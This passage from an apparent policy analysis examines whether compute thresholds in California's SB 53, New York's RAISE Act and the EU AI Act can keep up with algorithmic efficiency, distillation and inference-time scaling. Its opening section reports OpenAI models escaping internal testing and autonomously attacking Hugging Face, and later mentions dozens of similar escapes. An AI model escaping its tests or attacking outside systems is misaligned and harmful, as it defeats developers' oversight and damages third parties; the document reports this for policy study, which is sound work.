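An early version of California's SB 53 covered some models below the compute threshold, but legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the changes excluded foundation models below the threshold and removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. As a result, the state's yearly review can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can adopt one.

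### The Hugging Face incident

The first widely reported test of SB 53 involved OpenAI, a developer the law was plainly meant to cover. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #78*). The models had escaped from OpenAI's internal testing.

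*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold is based on harm and is separate from the law's compute threshold. Developers must report when their loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, or when a catastrophic risk materialises, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

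An incident can therefore fall outside the law because the model took too little compute to train, or because the harm was too small or of the wrong kind. Lowering the compute threshold would fix only the first problem. If a model trained with 10^27 operations broke into another company's systems, hurt nobody and did modest damage, its developer might still not have to report the incident.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). In November, the state published a review of its AI safety laws, prepared with advice from four outside experts. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework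 is getting even stronger*, 2026). The review recommends that companies report a wider range of incidents. It also recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown.

These proposals would make the law less sensitive to efficiency gains, because a standard that covers every developer applies no matter how little compute a model took to train. But it would also cover the many developers whose models pose no serious risk, whom the compute threshold was meant to exempt. The state could extend incident reporting to small developers without giving most of them much to do, because a developer whose model has never broken into anything has no break-in to report. But a report comes after the harm, so it can't replace precautions taken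 during training.

### Effective compute as a repair

Researchers have proposed keeping compute as the index but adjusting it for better methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

E = C × G

Here C is the model's training compute and G is the gain. If methods have become nine times as efficient since the reference date, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what a developer using the old methods would have needed to train an equally capable model. This model would be covered by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in effective compute, but not by the same threshold in training compute. Some AI companies have used effective compute in their own policies to decide when to repeat safety tests.

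G is hard to estimate. If a regulator used a published average for the whole field, the result would depend on which average it chose. Take a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date. At a gain of 3 times a year, its effective compute is 9 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26. At 60 times a year, it is 3.6 × 10^28, or 360 times the threshold. The uncertainty in C is small by comparison.

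Applying an average efficiency gain to every developer also has the same effect as lowering the ordinary threshold on a schedule. At 3 times a year, the EU's 2023 threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have fallen to about 3.7 × 10^23 by 2026. That is less than four times the figure at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so much of the lower tier would have moved into the stricter one. An average is also too low for the developers with the best methods, so it would underestimate the models that most concern a regulator.

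A developer can estimate its own gain over the reference methods by training small models both ways at several sizes, measuring how much compute each method needs for the same result, and extending the trend to full size. An outsider would need enough chips to repeat the experiments, as well as the developer's code, data and training settings, which are among its most valuable secrets. Cloud billing records and electricity use help establish C, but not G. Even the developer's own estimate is partly a guess, because nobody trains a frontier-sized model with outdated methods to check it. If the advantage of new methods grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, small experiments may give the wrong figure.

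An outsider could instead estimate effective compute by testing the finished model and working out how much compute the old methods would have needed for the same score. But the threshold would then depend on the test score, with effective compute as just another unit for expressing it. The regulator would lose the main advantage of compute, which is that the figure is available before training begins, and would depend on tests that a developer can game. A developer near the threshold would also have a reason to choose a test on which its new methods brought little improvement.

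Effective compute is therefore more useful inside a company than in a law. A developer that knows its own methods can use effective compute to notice when a new model is a much bigger step than its training budget suggests. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's figures for both C and G, and would have almost no way to check G.

### Would limits on compute slow the gains?

Better methods come from experiments that use compute, so a government might hope to slow algorithmic progress by restricting researchers' access to chips. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *The Closing Window* a year later, examined this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in those models or their predecessors. For each one,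 he went back to the original paper, added up the compute used to train all the models in its experiments, and noted the total speed of the chips.

Most of the figures are far below the compute thresholds in AI law. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main steps, took about 6 × 10^20, or about 1/16,000 of the EU threshold. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematical work faster and researchers didn't need to train a full model to confirm the result. Some of these still required many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over a large cluster, needed hardware about as fast as 50 Nvidia H100s.

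Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could still have developed under a cap on either the total operations they may use or the speed of the hardware they may own. Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. Both caps are far stricter than anything in current law. SB 53 and the AI Act don't cap compute, and their thresholds are many times higher than the scale of the research that produced these improvements.

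These results probably overstate how much a cap would slow research, because researchers under a cap would waste less, stop unpromising experiments sooner, or run fewer chips for longer. But the published papers leave out failed experiments, and often leave out the later, larger tests that showed an improvement still worked at scale, so each discovery took more compute than the papers report. Barnett studied only pre-training methods in openly released models, and the secret methods of the largest laboratories may have needed much more compute.

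A count of improvements also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. Weighting them by importance might make the caps look even weaker, because Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023, and its inventors' experiments would have fitted easily under both caps.

Future improvements may be easier to restrict because innovations have been using more compute. Compute use grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that took a measurable number of operations, and hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year across the full list. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could slow progress, and it would be 10 to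 100 times below the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

By 2026, Barnett had concluded that a government trying to hold back AI for more than a few months would have to restrict some AI research. Barnett was studying a proposal that goes much further than SB 53 or the AI Act. Governments would ban training above a compute threshold and place all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. Efficiency gains would weaken the ban. As dangerous models took less compute to train, governments would have to lower the threshold, and eventually developers could train such models on groups of chips too small to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

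Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because a government can collect chips but can't make researchers forget a method. Enforcing limits on research would be intrusive, since governments would have to track the relatively few people able to advance the field and interview them regularly about their work. The limits could also fail if those people moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

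## Can distillation put a strong model under the threshold?

Better training methods reduce the compute that any developer needs for a given ability. Distillation does so only for developers who can use a stronger model, called the teacher, because the new model, called the student, relies on training already done for the teacher.

### How distillation works and what it transfers

The developer gives the teacher a large set of questions or tasks and collects its answers, usually with the reasoning written out and often with many attempts at each question. It discards poor answers, for example by checking mathematical answers against known solutions or running code to see whether it works. It then trains the student to predict the text of the remaining answers one token at a time. The student learns from complete, correct solutions, so it can skip much of the trial and error it would need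 to find them alone.

In an older version of the method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the finished text, but companies that sell access to their models rarely provide them in full.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning as ways to train smaller models. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them worked reasoning on subjects such as mathematics and programming, and fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead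 trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without examples from R1.

The fine-tuning took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1/4,500 of what Alibaba had used to pre-train the student.

Broad knowledge transfers less well than reasoning skill. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 83.9% of the problems on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions with four options, it scored only 33.8%, against R1's 71.5%, and guessing would have scored 25%. The gap is wider in science partly because the student started from a model that Alibaba had built for mathematics. But a small model also has less room to store facts, and a few hundred thousand worked examples contain relatively few.

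In research that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on synthetic data (text written by other models) raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. But small models still seemed less able than large ones to reason across many subjects.

Whether distillation can put a dangerous model under a safety law's threshold depends partly on which abilities make it dangerous. Distillation probably works well for finding and exploiting software flaws, because that ability depends heavily on programming skill and a developer can check the teacher's attempts automatically. An ability that depends on a wide range of obscure biological knowledge is probably harder to pass to a small student.

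### One student, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a student with 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens. By the 6ND formula, this takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A teacher with 2 × 10^11 parameters wrote 10^12 of those tokens. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, according to Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. The teacher's writing therefore adds

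2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

and brings the total to 10^24. Long texts cost somewhat more, since the teacher also has to refer back to earlier tokens. With 32,000 tokens to refer back to, a teacher of this size might need about a fifth more compute.

The teacher's own training took far more. If its developer trained it on 2 × 10^13 tokens, that was 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above 10^26, as in California and New York? |
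|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Also the text the teacher wrote for it | 10^24 | No | No |
| Also nine discarded answers for each one kept | 4.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also the teacher's own training | 2.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Under every rule the student is above 10^23 FLOP, where the EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models begin. Only the last rule puts it in the stricter tier.

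There is a case for counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, because without the teacher the student would have needed much more compute to gain the same ability. But a developer can use one teacher for a hundred students, and this rule would add the full 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to each. A tiny model distilled from a large teacher to sort e-mail would be in the same tier as the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues found no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's compute contributes to the student's ability.

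Even this rule would not have covered DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Alibaba pre-trained the starting model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1, the teacher, took roughly 4.1 × 10^24, including its reinforcement learning. The total of 7.6 × 10^24 is still below the EU threshold because R1 itself took relatively little compute to train.

### What the law counts

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. Discarded answers count too, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. In the earlier example, the student would pass 10^25 FLOP only if the developer kept fewer than about one answer in 24.

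Developers could use two of the exclusions to avoid the threshold. Publicly accessible synthetic data does not count toward the total, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the web. A developer just above the threshold could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, although its competitors could then use it. Failed experiments in generating data don't count either, so a developer has an incentive to describe a batch of rejected answers as a failed experiment.

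Erben and colleagues would not count any compute behind text written by a teacher model, because any developer could reuse that text, like text written by people. They would count the teacher's compute when the teacher supplies probabilities during the student's training. They acknowledge that leaving out the compute behind text conflicts with the AI Act's recital, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

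*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it secret and sells only a student below the threshold. The EU guidelines don't clearly settle this case. They count a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small model distilled from the provider's own systemic-risk model might therefore count as the same model and share its duties. If the student had its own large pre-training run, the provider could more easily argue that it was a new model, in which case the teacher's training would not count.

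New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models explicitly. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined frontier models in two ways, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a site for law firms' briefings. One definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other covered models made by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

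The amended act that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, according to the law-firm briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model only by a threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a student model below that threshold will not count as a frontier model, however strong its teacher.

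The original clause was quite narrow and would not have covered the example student. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the student would have cost around $700,000, including the cost of generating the teacher's text. That is far below the $5 million minimum. The teacher, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, was also not a frontier model. The original act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so it would also have left out a start-up that distilled a frontier model.

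The clause would have made the most difference for a large company distilling its own frontier model. Under the amended act, that company is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, even if it never releases the teacher. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But it does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the student, the model the public will use.

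Pistillo and Villalobos recount that the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 also covered models below its compute threshold if they could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have included a strong distilled model, however little compute its training took. The legislature dropped the provision before it passed the bill.

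### Distilling a rival's model

A developer that distils a rival's model through its public interface would struggle to follow even the Commission's rule on synthetic data. It knows how many tokens it bought, but to calculate the compute used to generate them, it also needs the model's number of active parameters, which the leading US companies generally keep secret. Erben and colleagues point out that the developer can't measure the compute from hardware either, because the computation runs on machines it can't inspect.

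The price of a teacher's tokens is a poor proxy for the compute used to generate them. If the rival charged $10 per million tokens, the example's 10^12 tokens would cost $10 million. At the 2024 price of compute, that would pay for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 36 times what the teacher used. A developer that reported this figure would wrongly place its student in the stricter tier, and its estimate would be far outside the Commission's 30% margin.

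The rival's training compute is at least as hard to find out, but a law could work without the exact figure. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the rules to a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. The student's developer would then only need to know whether the teacher is above it. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so a developer in the EU could often look this up.

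Enforcing such a rule would be harder. AI companies usually forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a developer that does so has a reason to hide it. Regulators could not easily detect it from the training data, because it is hard to tell whether text is synthetic or which model wrote it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that distillation, like developers' compute figures, lacks independent checks. The company selling access can notice more easily, since its records show which customers buy unusual amounts of text, but a customer can divide its purchases among many accounts.

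Pistillo and Villalobos also propose a threshold ten times lower for students, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The example student would be right at that limit. The factor of ten is a rough guess, based partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers. In the experiments they cite, distillation cut compute by a factor of between 2.5 and 50. If the lower threshold applied to any model trained with synthetic data, it could also cover many developers whose models learned little from a teacher.

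### Other ways to build on an existing model

Pistillo and Villalobos describe distillation as one of several ways to reuse trained models. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one through reinforcement learning, and the new model can eventually surpass it. In a 2018 experiment, a kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps. Reincarnation uses earlier trained systems to speed up the training of a new one. In experiments, it cut the compute needed to match the earlier system by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. These experiments used systems that act in simulated environments such as video games, so the figures may not carry over to language models. If language models behave similarly, reuse helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead.

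A developer can also add parameters to a smaller model it has already trained, then continue the training. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this uses 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. The 76% figure came from an image-recognition model, and the same method reduced compute by 39% and 60% for two language models. With a 50% reduction, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch takes 7.5 × 10^24 and falls below the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to add the smaller model's training compute, but in one experiment that was only 1% of the total, so including it would rarely change the result.

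Developers used to have a simpler way round a threshold. They could train a smaller model to just below it, then fine-tune the model as a separate step. President Biden's executive order did not specify whether the second step counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They chose this figure because, according to a scaling law, about 14% more compute reduces a model's prediction errors by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can distinguish from chance.

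The EU, California and New York now count a developer's own fine-tuning without any such minimum, so splitting training into steps no longer helps a developer stay under the threshold. But fine-tuning that uses as little compute as DeepSeek's barely changes a model's total training compute. DeepSeek's changes to other companies' models were also far below the one-third cutoff above which the European Commission treats whoever modifies a model as a provider.

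### Would a short lag prove distillation?

If followers catch up quickly with the leading models, that might look like evidence of distillation. For example, the best model with downloadable weights might be three months behind the best closed models, whose weights are private.

Distillation could explain such a short lag. Training a leading model usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. Planning takes additional time, so a follower could hardly plan and finish a large training run within three months of a rival's release. But it could use the rival's answers to fine-tune a model it already had.

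But the lag would look the same if followers were doing similar work independently. They read much of the same research, train on much of the same public text, and may have started their training runs long before the rival's release. A follower can also narrow the gap on benchmarks by training for the kinds of questions those benchmarks contain. Better evidence of distillation would be the seller's records of bulk purchases, or a student model that repeated its teacher's unusual mistakes.

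The lag also wouldn't show how much compute the follower used. A developer could catch up in three months with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP or one trained on 10^26, and only the first would be below the thresholds in the EU and the US states.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can use the model as a teacher on their own chips. Its number of parameters is public, so they can easily calculate the compute used to generate synthetic data. But they don't have to buy that data from anyone, so no seller would have a record of it.

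## What happens when capability is bought after training?

Anyone who can run a model can use inference-time scaling, whether they trained the model, bought access to it or downloaded its weights. This doesn't add to the model's training compute, so a model below a training-compute threshold stays below it however much compute people use to run it.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

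The simplest way to use more compute with a trained model is to let it write more before it answers. It can then work through the problem in steps, check the result and go back over its mistakes. An agent (a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment) can do this for millions of tokens. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it replaces older parts of the work with summaries.

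Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts, and a person or program then selects an answer. If each attempt has a probability p of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand make it almost certain. But someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. A program can test whether code runs or whether a break-in worked, and for questions with short answers, the developer can take the most common answer. Good medical advice is much harder to pick out automatically. Extra attempts also achieve nothing if a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99, even though its average success rate is still 1%.

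A team of agents combines both methods. One copy of the model divides up a task, other copies work on the parts in parallel, and others check the results. All of them use the same weights, so a team of a thousand has the same training compute as a single agent. Ansari points out that some of an agent's ability comes from the surrounding software, which supplies its tools and memory. Training compute doesn't measure that contribution either.

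Reinforcement learning after pre-training also makes a model produce many attempts, but the developer uses them to change the weights, so it counts as training. It can be a large part of total training compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research centre GovAI, cites an account that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, or about 10^26 FLOP.

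Reinforcement learning also makes computation after training more useful, because it teaches a model to reason productively at length. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it has let models do tasks that no amount of extra computation during use had made possible before. A training compute threshold counts the computation used to teach the model to reason this way, but not the computation users pay for when the model reasons.

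### The cost of a thousand attempts

A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. A thousand attempts at a task, each a million tokens long, therefore take

2 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/45,000 of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP needed to train such a model on 15 trillion tokens. Even if referring back to earlier text made the attempts take five times as much compute, they would use only 1/9,000 of the training compute.

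At the 2024 price of compute, the thousand attempts would cost $140. A customer who bought the tokens at $10 per million would pay $10,000, which a criminal group could easily afford. The cost of a single task therefore does little to deter misuse, and the task uses far too little compute to reach a threshold designed for training.

### How much training can extra inference replace?

Running a trained model is called inference. Researchers express the value of extra inference as an exchange rate, which is how much more training would have brought the same improvement. Ord cites a 2023 estimate that 10 times as much inference compute helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos give one rate for most tasks and another for mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answers.

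*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used public benchmark results to estimate the rate at which inference can substitute for training compute. Leading models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but these token counts imply about 14-fold.

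| Estimate | Increase in inference | Training compute it replaces | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10 times | 3 to 10 times | General |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | Most tasks |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Mathematics and coding |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 14 to 25 times as many tokens | 10 times | Science questions |

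The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not all independent, because Villalobos also co-wrote the 2023 study that Ord cites. Ruiloba Portilla's figure is in tokens, which probably overstates the extra compute, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses fewer operations per token. The data also leave out making repeated attempts and selecting among them, which may be the most effective way to use a weak model on problems with checkable answers.

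A developer can get more out of compute spent after training by planning for it before training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 small models to find the best use of a fixed amount of training compute when users will make many attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual rules recommend, because each attempt then takes less compute. A model with one billion parameters can make 70 attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. A developer that wanted to stay under a training threshold could use this to get more ability from the same number of training operations. However, the largest model tested had only 901 million parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

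### Tasks that needed a larger budget

Models can complete some tasks only with a large enough token budget. *More compute, more capability*, an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, using 30 million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold.

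AISI also measured the longest cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, judged by how long the tasks take a skilled human. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. Progress takes more compute as tasks get harder, though. In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so steady improvement requires exponentially more compute.

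The gains from extra inference compute depend heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

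Feedback explains some of this variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, a larger budget added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when they did not. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets this kind of feedback from the target, while someone trying to make a biological weapon has to wait for slow and uncertain laboratory results. Extra inference is therefore likely to increase the danger from cyberattacks sooner than from biological weapons.

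These results also mean that a test with a small budget can understate what a model can do, which is a problem for duties tied to test results.

### What a training threshold still catches

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. The first model would be below the EU and California thresholds but perform like a model well above both. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, replacing a thousandfold increase in training compute would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens, so Ord's 10,000 is reasonable if the rate holds for an increase that large.

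Using more compute at inference may not keep improving a model's performance. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models released in every half-year studied, and performance stopped improving past some number of tokens. Epoch AI says that training and inference compute can replace each other only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. But this limit has been moving. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A legislature can't assume that the next models will level off where today's do.

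Strong base models keep their advantage because they benefit from extra inference too. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. How much a model gains from extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI released two models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on another benchmark the smaller model gained more. For these reasons, both Ord and Ruiloba Portilla would keep training thresholds. The most capable systems are still likely to have used a great deal of training compute, so a threshold can identify them, even though it misses weaker models that extra inference has raised to the same level on a few tasks.

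Large computing fleets also remain important for using AI widely. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute to do a job, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord notes that stealing such a model's weights would be less useful to a business, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. But a thief who wanted help with only a few tasks, such as building a chemical or biological weapon, could afford it. The need for a large fleet therefore slows widespread use much more than a single catastrophic misuse.

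Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $500 two years later. A dangerous use that only governments and large companies could afford when the model came out may then be affordable to many more people.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers what happens if developers run out of good training data and larger pre-training runs stop producing much better models. The "pretraining frontier" is the highest level of ability developers can reach through pre-training alone. If the leaders get stuck there, other companies can catch up, and they may then advance in different and less predictable ways. Regulators would no longer have a short list of companies to watch or a rough forecast of what the next model will be able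 to do.

Caputo also writes that if progress comes from inference and synthetic data, the large companies will still have an advantage because they have the most chips, and regulators can keep concentrating on them. Compute would then remain a useful measure, but the law would have to count more than the compute used in the training run.

A developer can also use inference to train a model further. It lets the model compute for longer, trains it to give equally good answers without the extra time, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its final version was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves. Without searching, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks language models might improve through a similar loop, though it could stall early. The EU's threshold covers this case fairly well, because computation that produces training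 data counts towards the model's total.

### Counting inference in the total

Ansari found that the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the UK's voluntary code impose no duties based on inference compute. The later thresholds in California and New York don't count it either. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models tells developers to take inference compute into account, according to Ord, but this helps only if the model is already in the stricter tier.

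Caputo suggests counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. The company that serves the model could measure this from its own records, but the total would mostly reflect the model's popularity. Suppose 100 million people each use 5,000 tokens a day from the model with 10^11 parameters. That takes 10^23 FLOP a day, which after 90 days equals the 9 × 10^24 FLOP used in training. A popular service for recipes and homework could pass the EU threshold this way within days, while a thousand attempts at a cyberattack would barely change the total. A legislature that wants to cover widely used models can count users directly.

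Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators use the exchange rates to convert inference compute into equivalent training compute. By their rate for most tasks, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute would count as if it had been trained with 10^26. This comes closer to measuring ability, but the developer would have to know how its customers run the model and then choose a rate. A rate based on mathematics would greatly overstate how much extra inference improves medical advice. A harmless model could enter the stricter tier because one customer used it for very long proofs, and the developer of an open-weight model might never find out how much compute its users use.

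Ord describes a rule that a developer could apply before release. The law would keep a high threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them to reason at length. The developer would know how much pre-training compute it used and whether the model had this later training, so it would not have to monitor its users. The rule would have covered DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, which had about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. But it would also cover many ordinary models, since training for long reasoning is now common. If nearly every new model gets such training, the rule would lower the threshold for nearly all of them.

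### Reports from cloud providers

Caputo also proposes that cloud companies report unusually heavy inference to regulators, who could then investigate. Companies would have to report when inference on a model exceeded its training compute by a set amount, unless the customer was trusted or had permission.

Much of the necessary technology exists. Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all record how many tokens each request uses and which account sent it. Of the 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference in Ansari's survey, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Measuring the energy used by each request is much further off, and none of the four offers it.

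A company that serves its own model can convert tokens into FLOP because it knows the number of active parameters. A cloud company that just rents out chips may see only how heavily the chips are used. It can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of computation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this may become harder as the two kinds of work grow more alike.

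Choosing the reporting threshold is harder than measuring the compute. If the threshold were as high as the model's training compute, a customer could make 45,000 sets of a thousand attempts before the cloud company had to report anything. A threshold of 2 × 10^20 FLOP per customer would catch a single set, but a software company whose 1,000 programmers each used a million tokens a day would also reach it daily. Regulators would then have to ask what every large customer was doing. Caputo accepts that this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, and that dangerous uses may use too little compute to stand out.

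Customers could avoid a limit by dividing their work among accounts or running an open-weight model on their own machines. Ansari rated none of the 20 methods adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it is doing.

### Thresholds on computing capacity

A law can also apply to anyone who owns enough chips, regardless of how they use them. Biden's executive order required owners to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second. The owner can calculate this figure from the number and type of chips before anyone runs a model, and an inspector can count the chips.

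A cluster at that threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, could process 200 million tokens a second with the example model. That is enough for four million agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. A capacity threshold can therefore identify who can run AI on a huge scale, including companies that have never trained a large model. It would also cover cloud companies whose chips serve thousands of small customers, and any scientific supercomputer fast enough to qualify.

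The same cluster could process the thousand attempts of a million tokens each in five seconds. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could do it in about 17 hours at the same utilisation, or in a few days at the lower utilisation common when models generate text. Lowering the threshold enough to include such a server would cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

Owners and customers could also divide the work among data centres. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warned that developers could evade identity checks at data centres by splitting a training run into pieces small enough to stay below the limit at each one. Splitting training is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights. Separate attempts at a task don't need to communicate, so a user can run them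 in as many data centres as will rent out chips.

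## Can fixed dates and intervals keep up?

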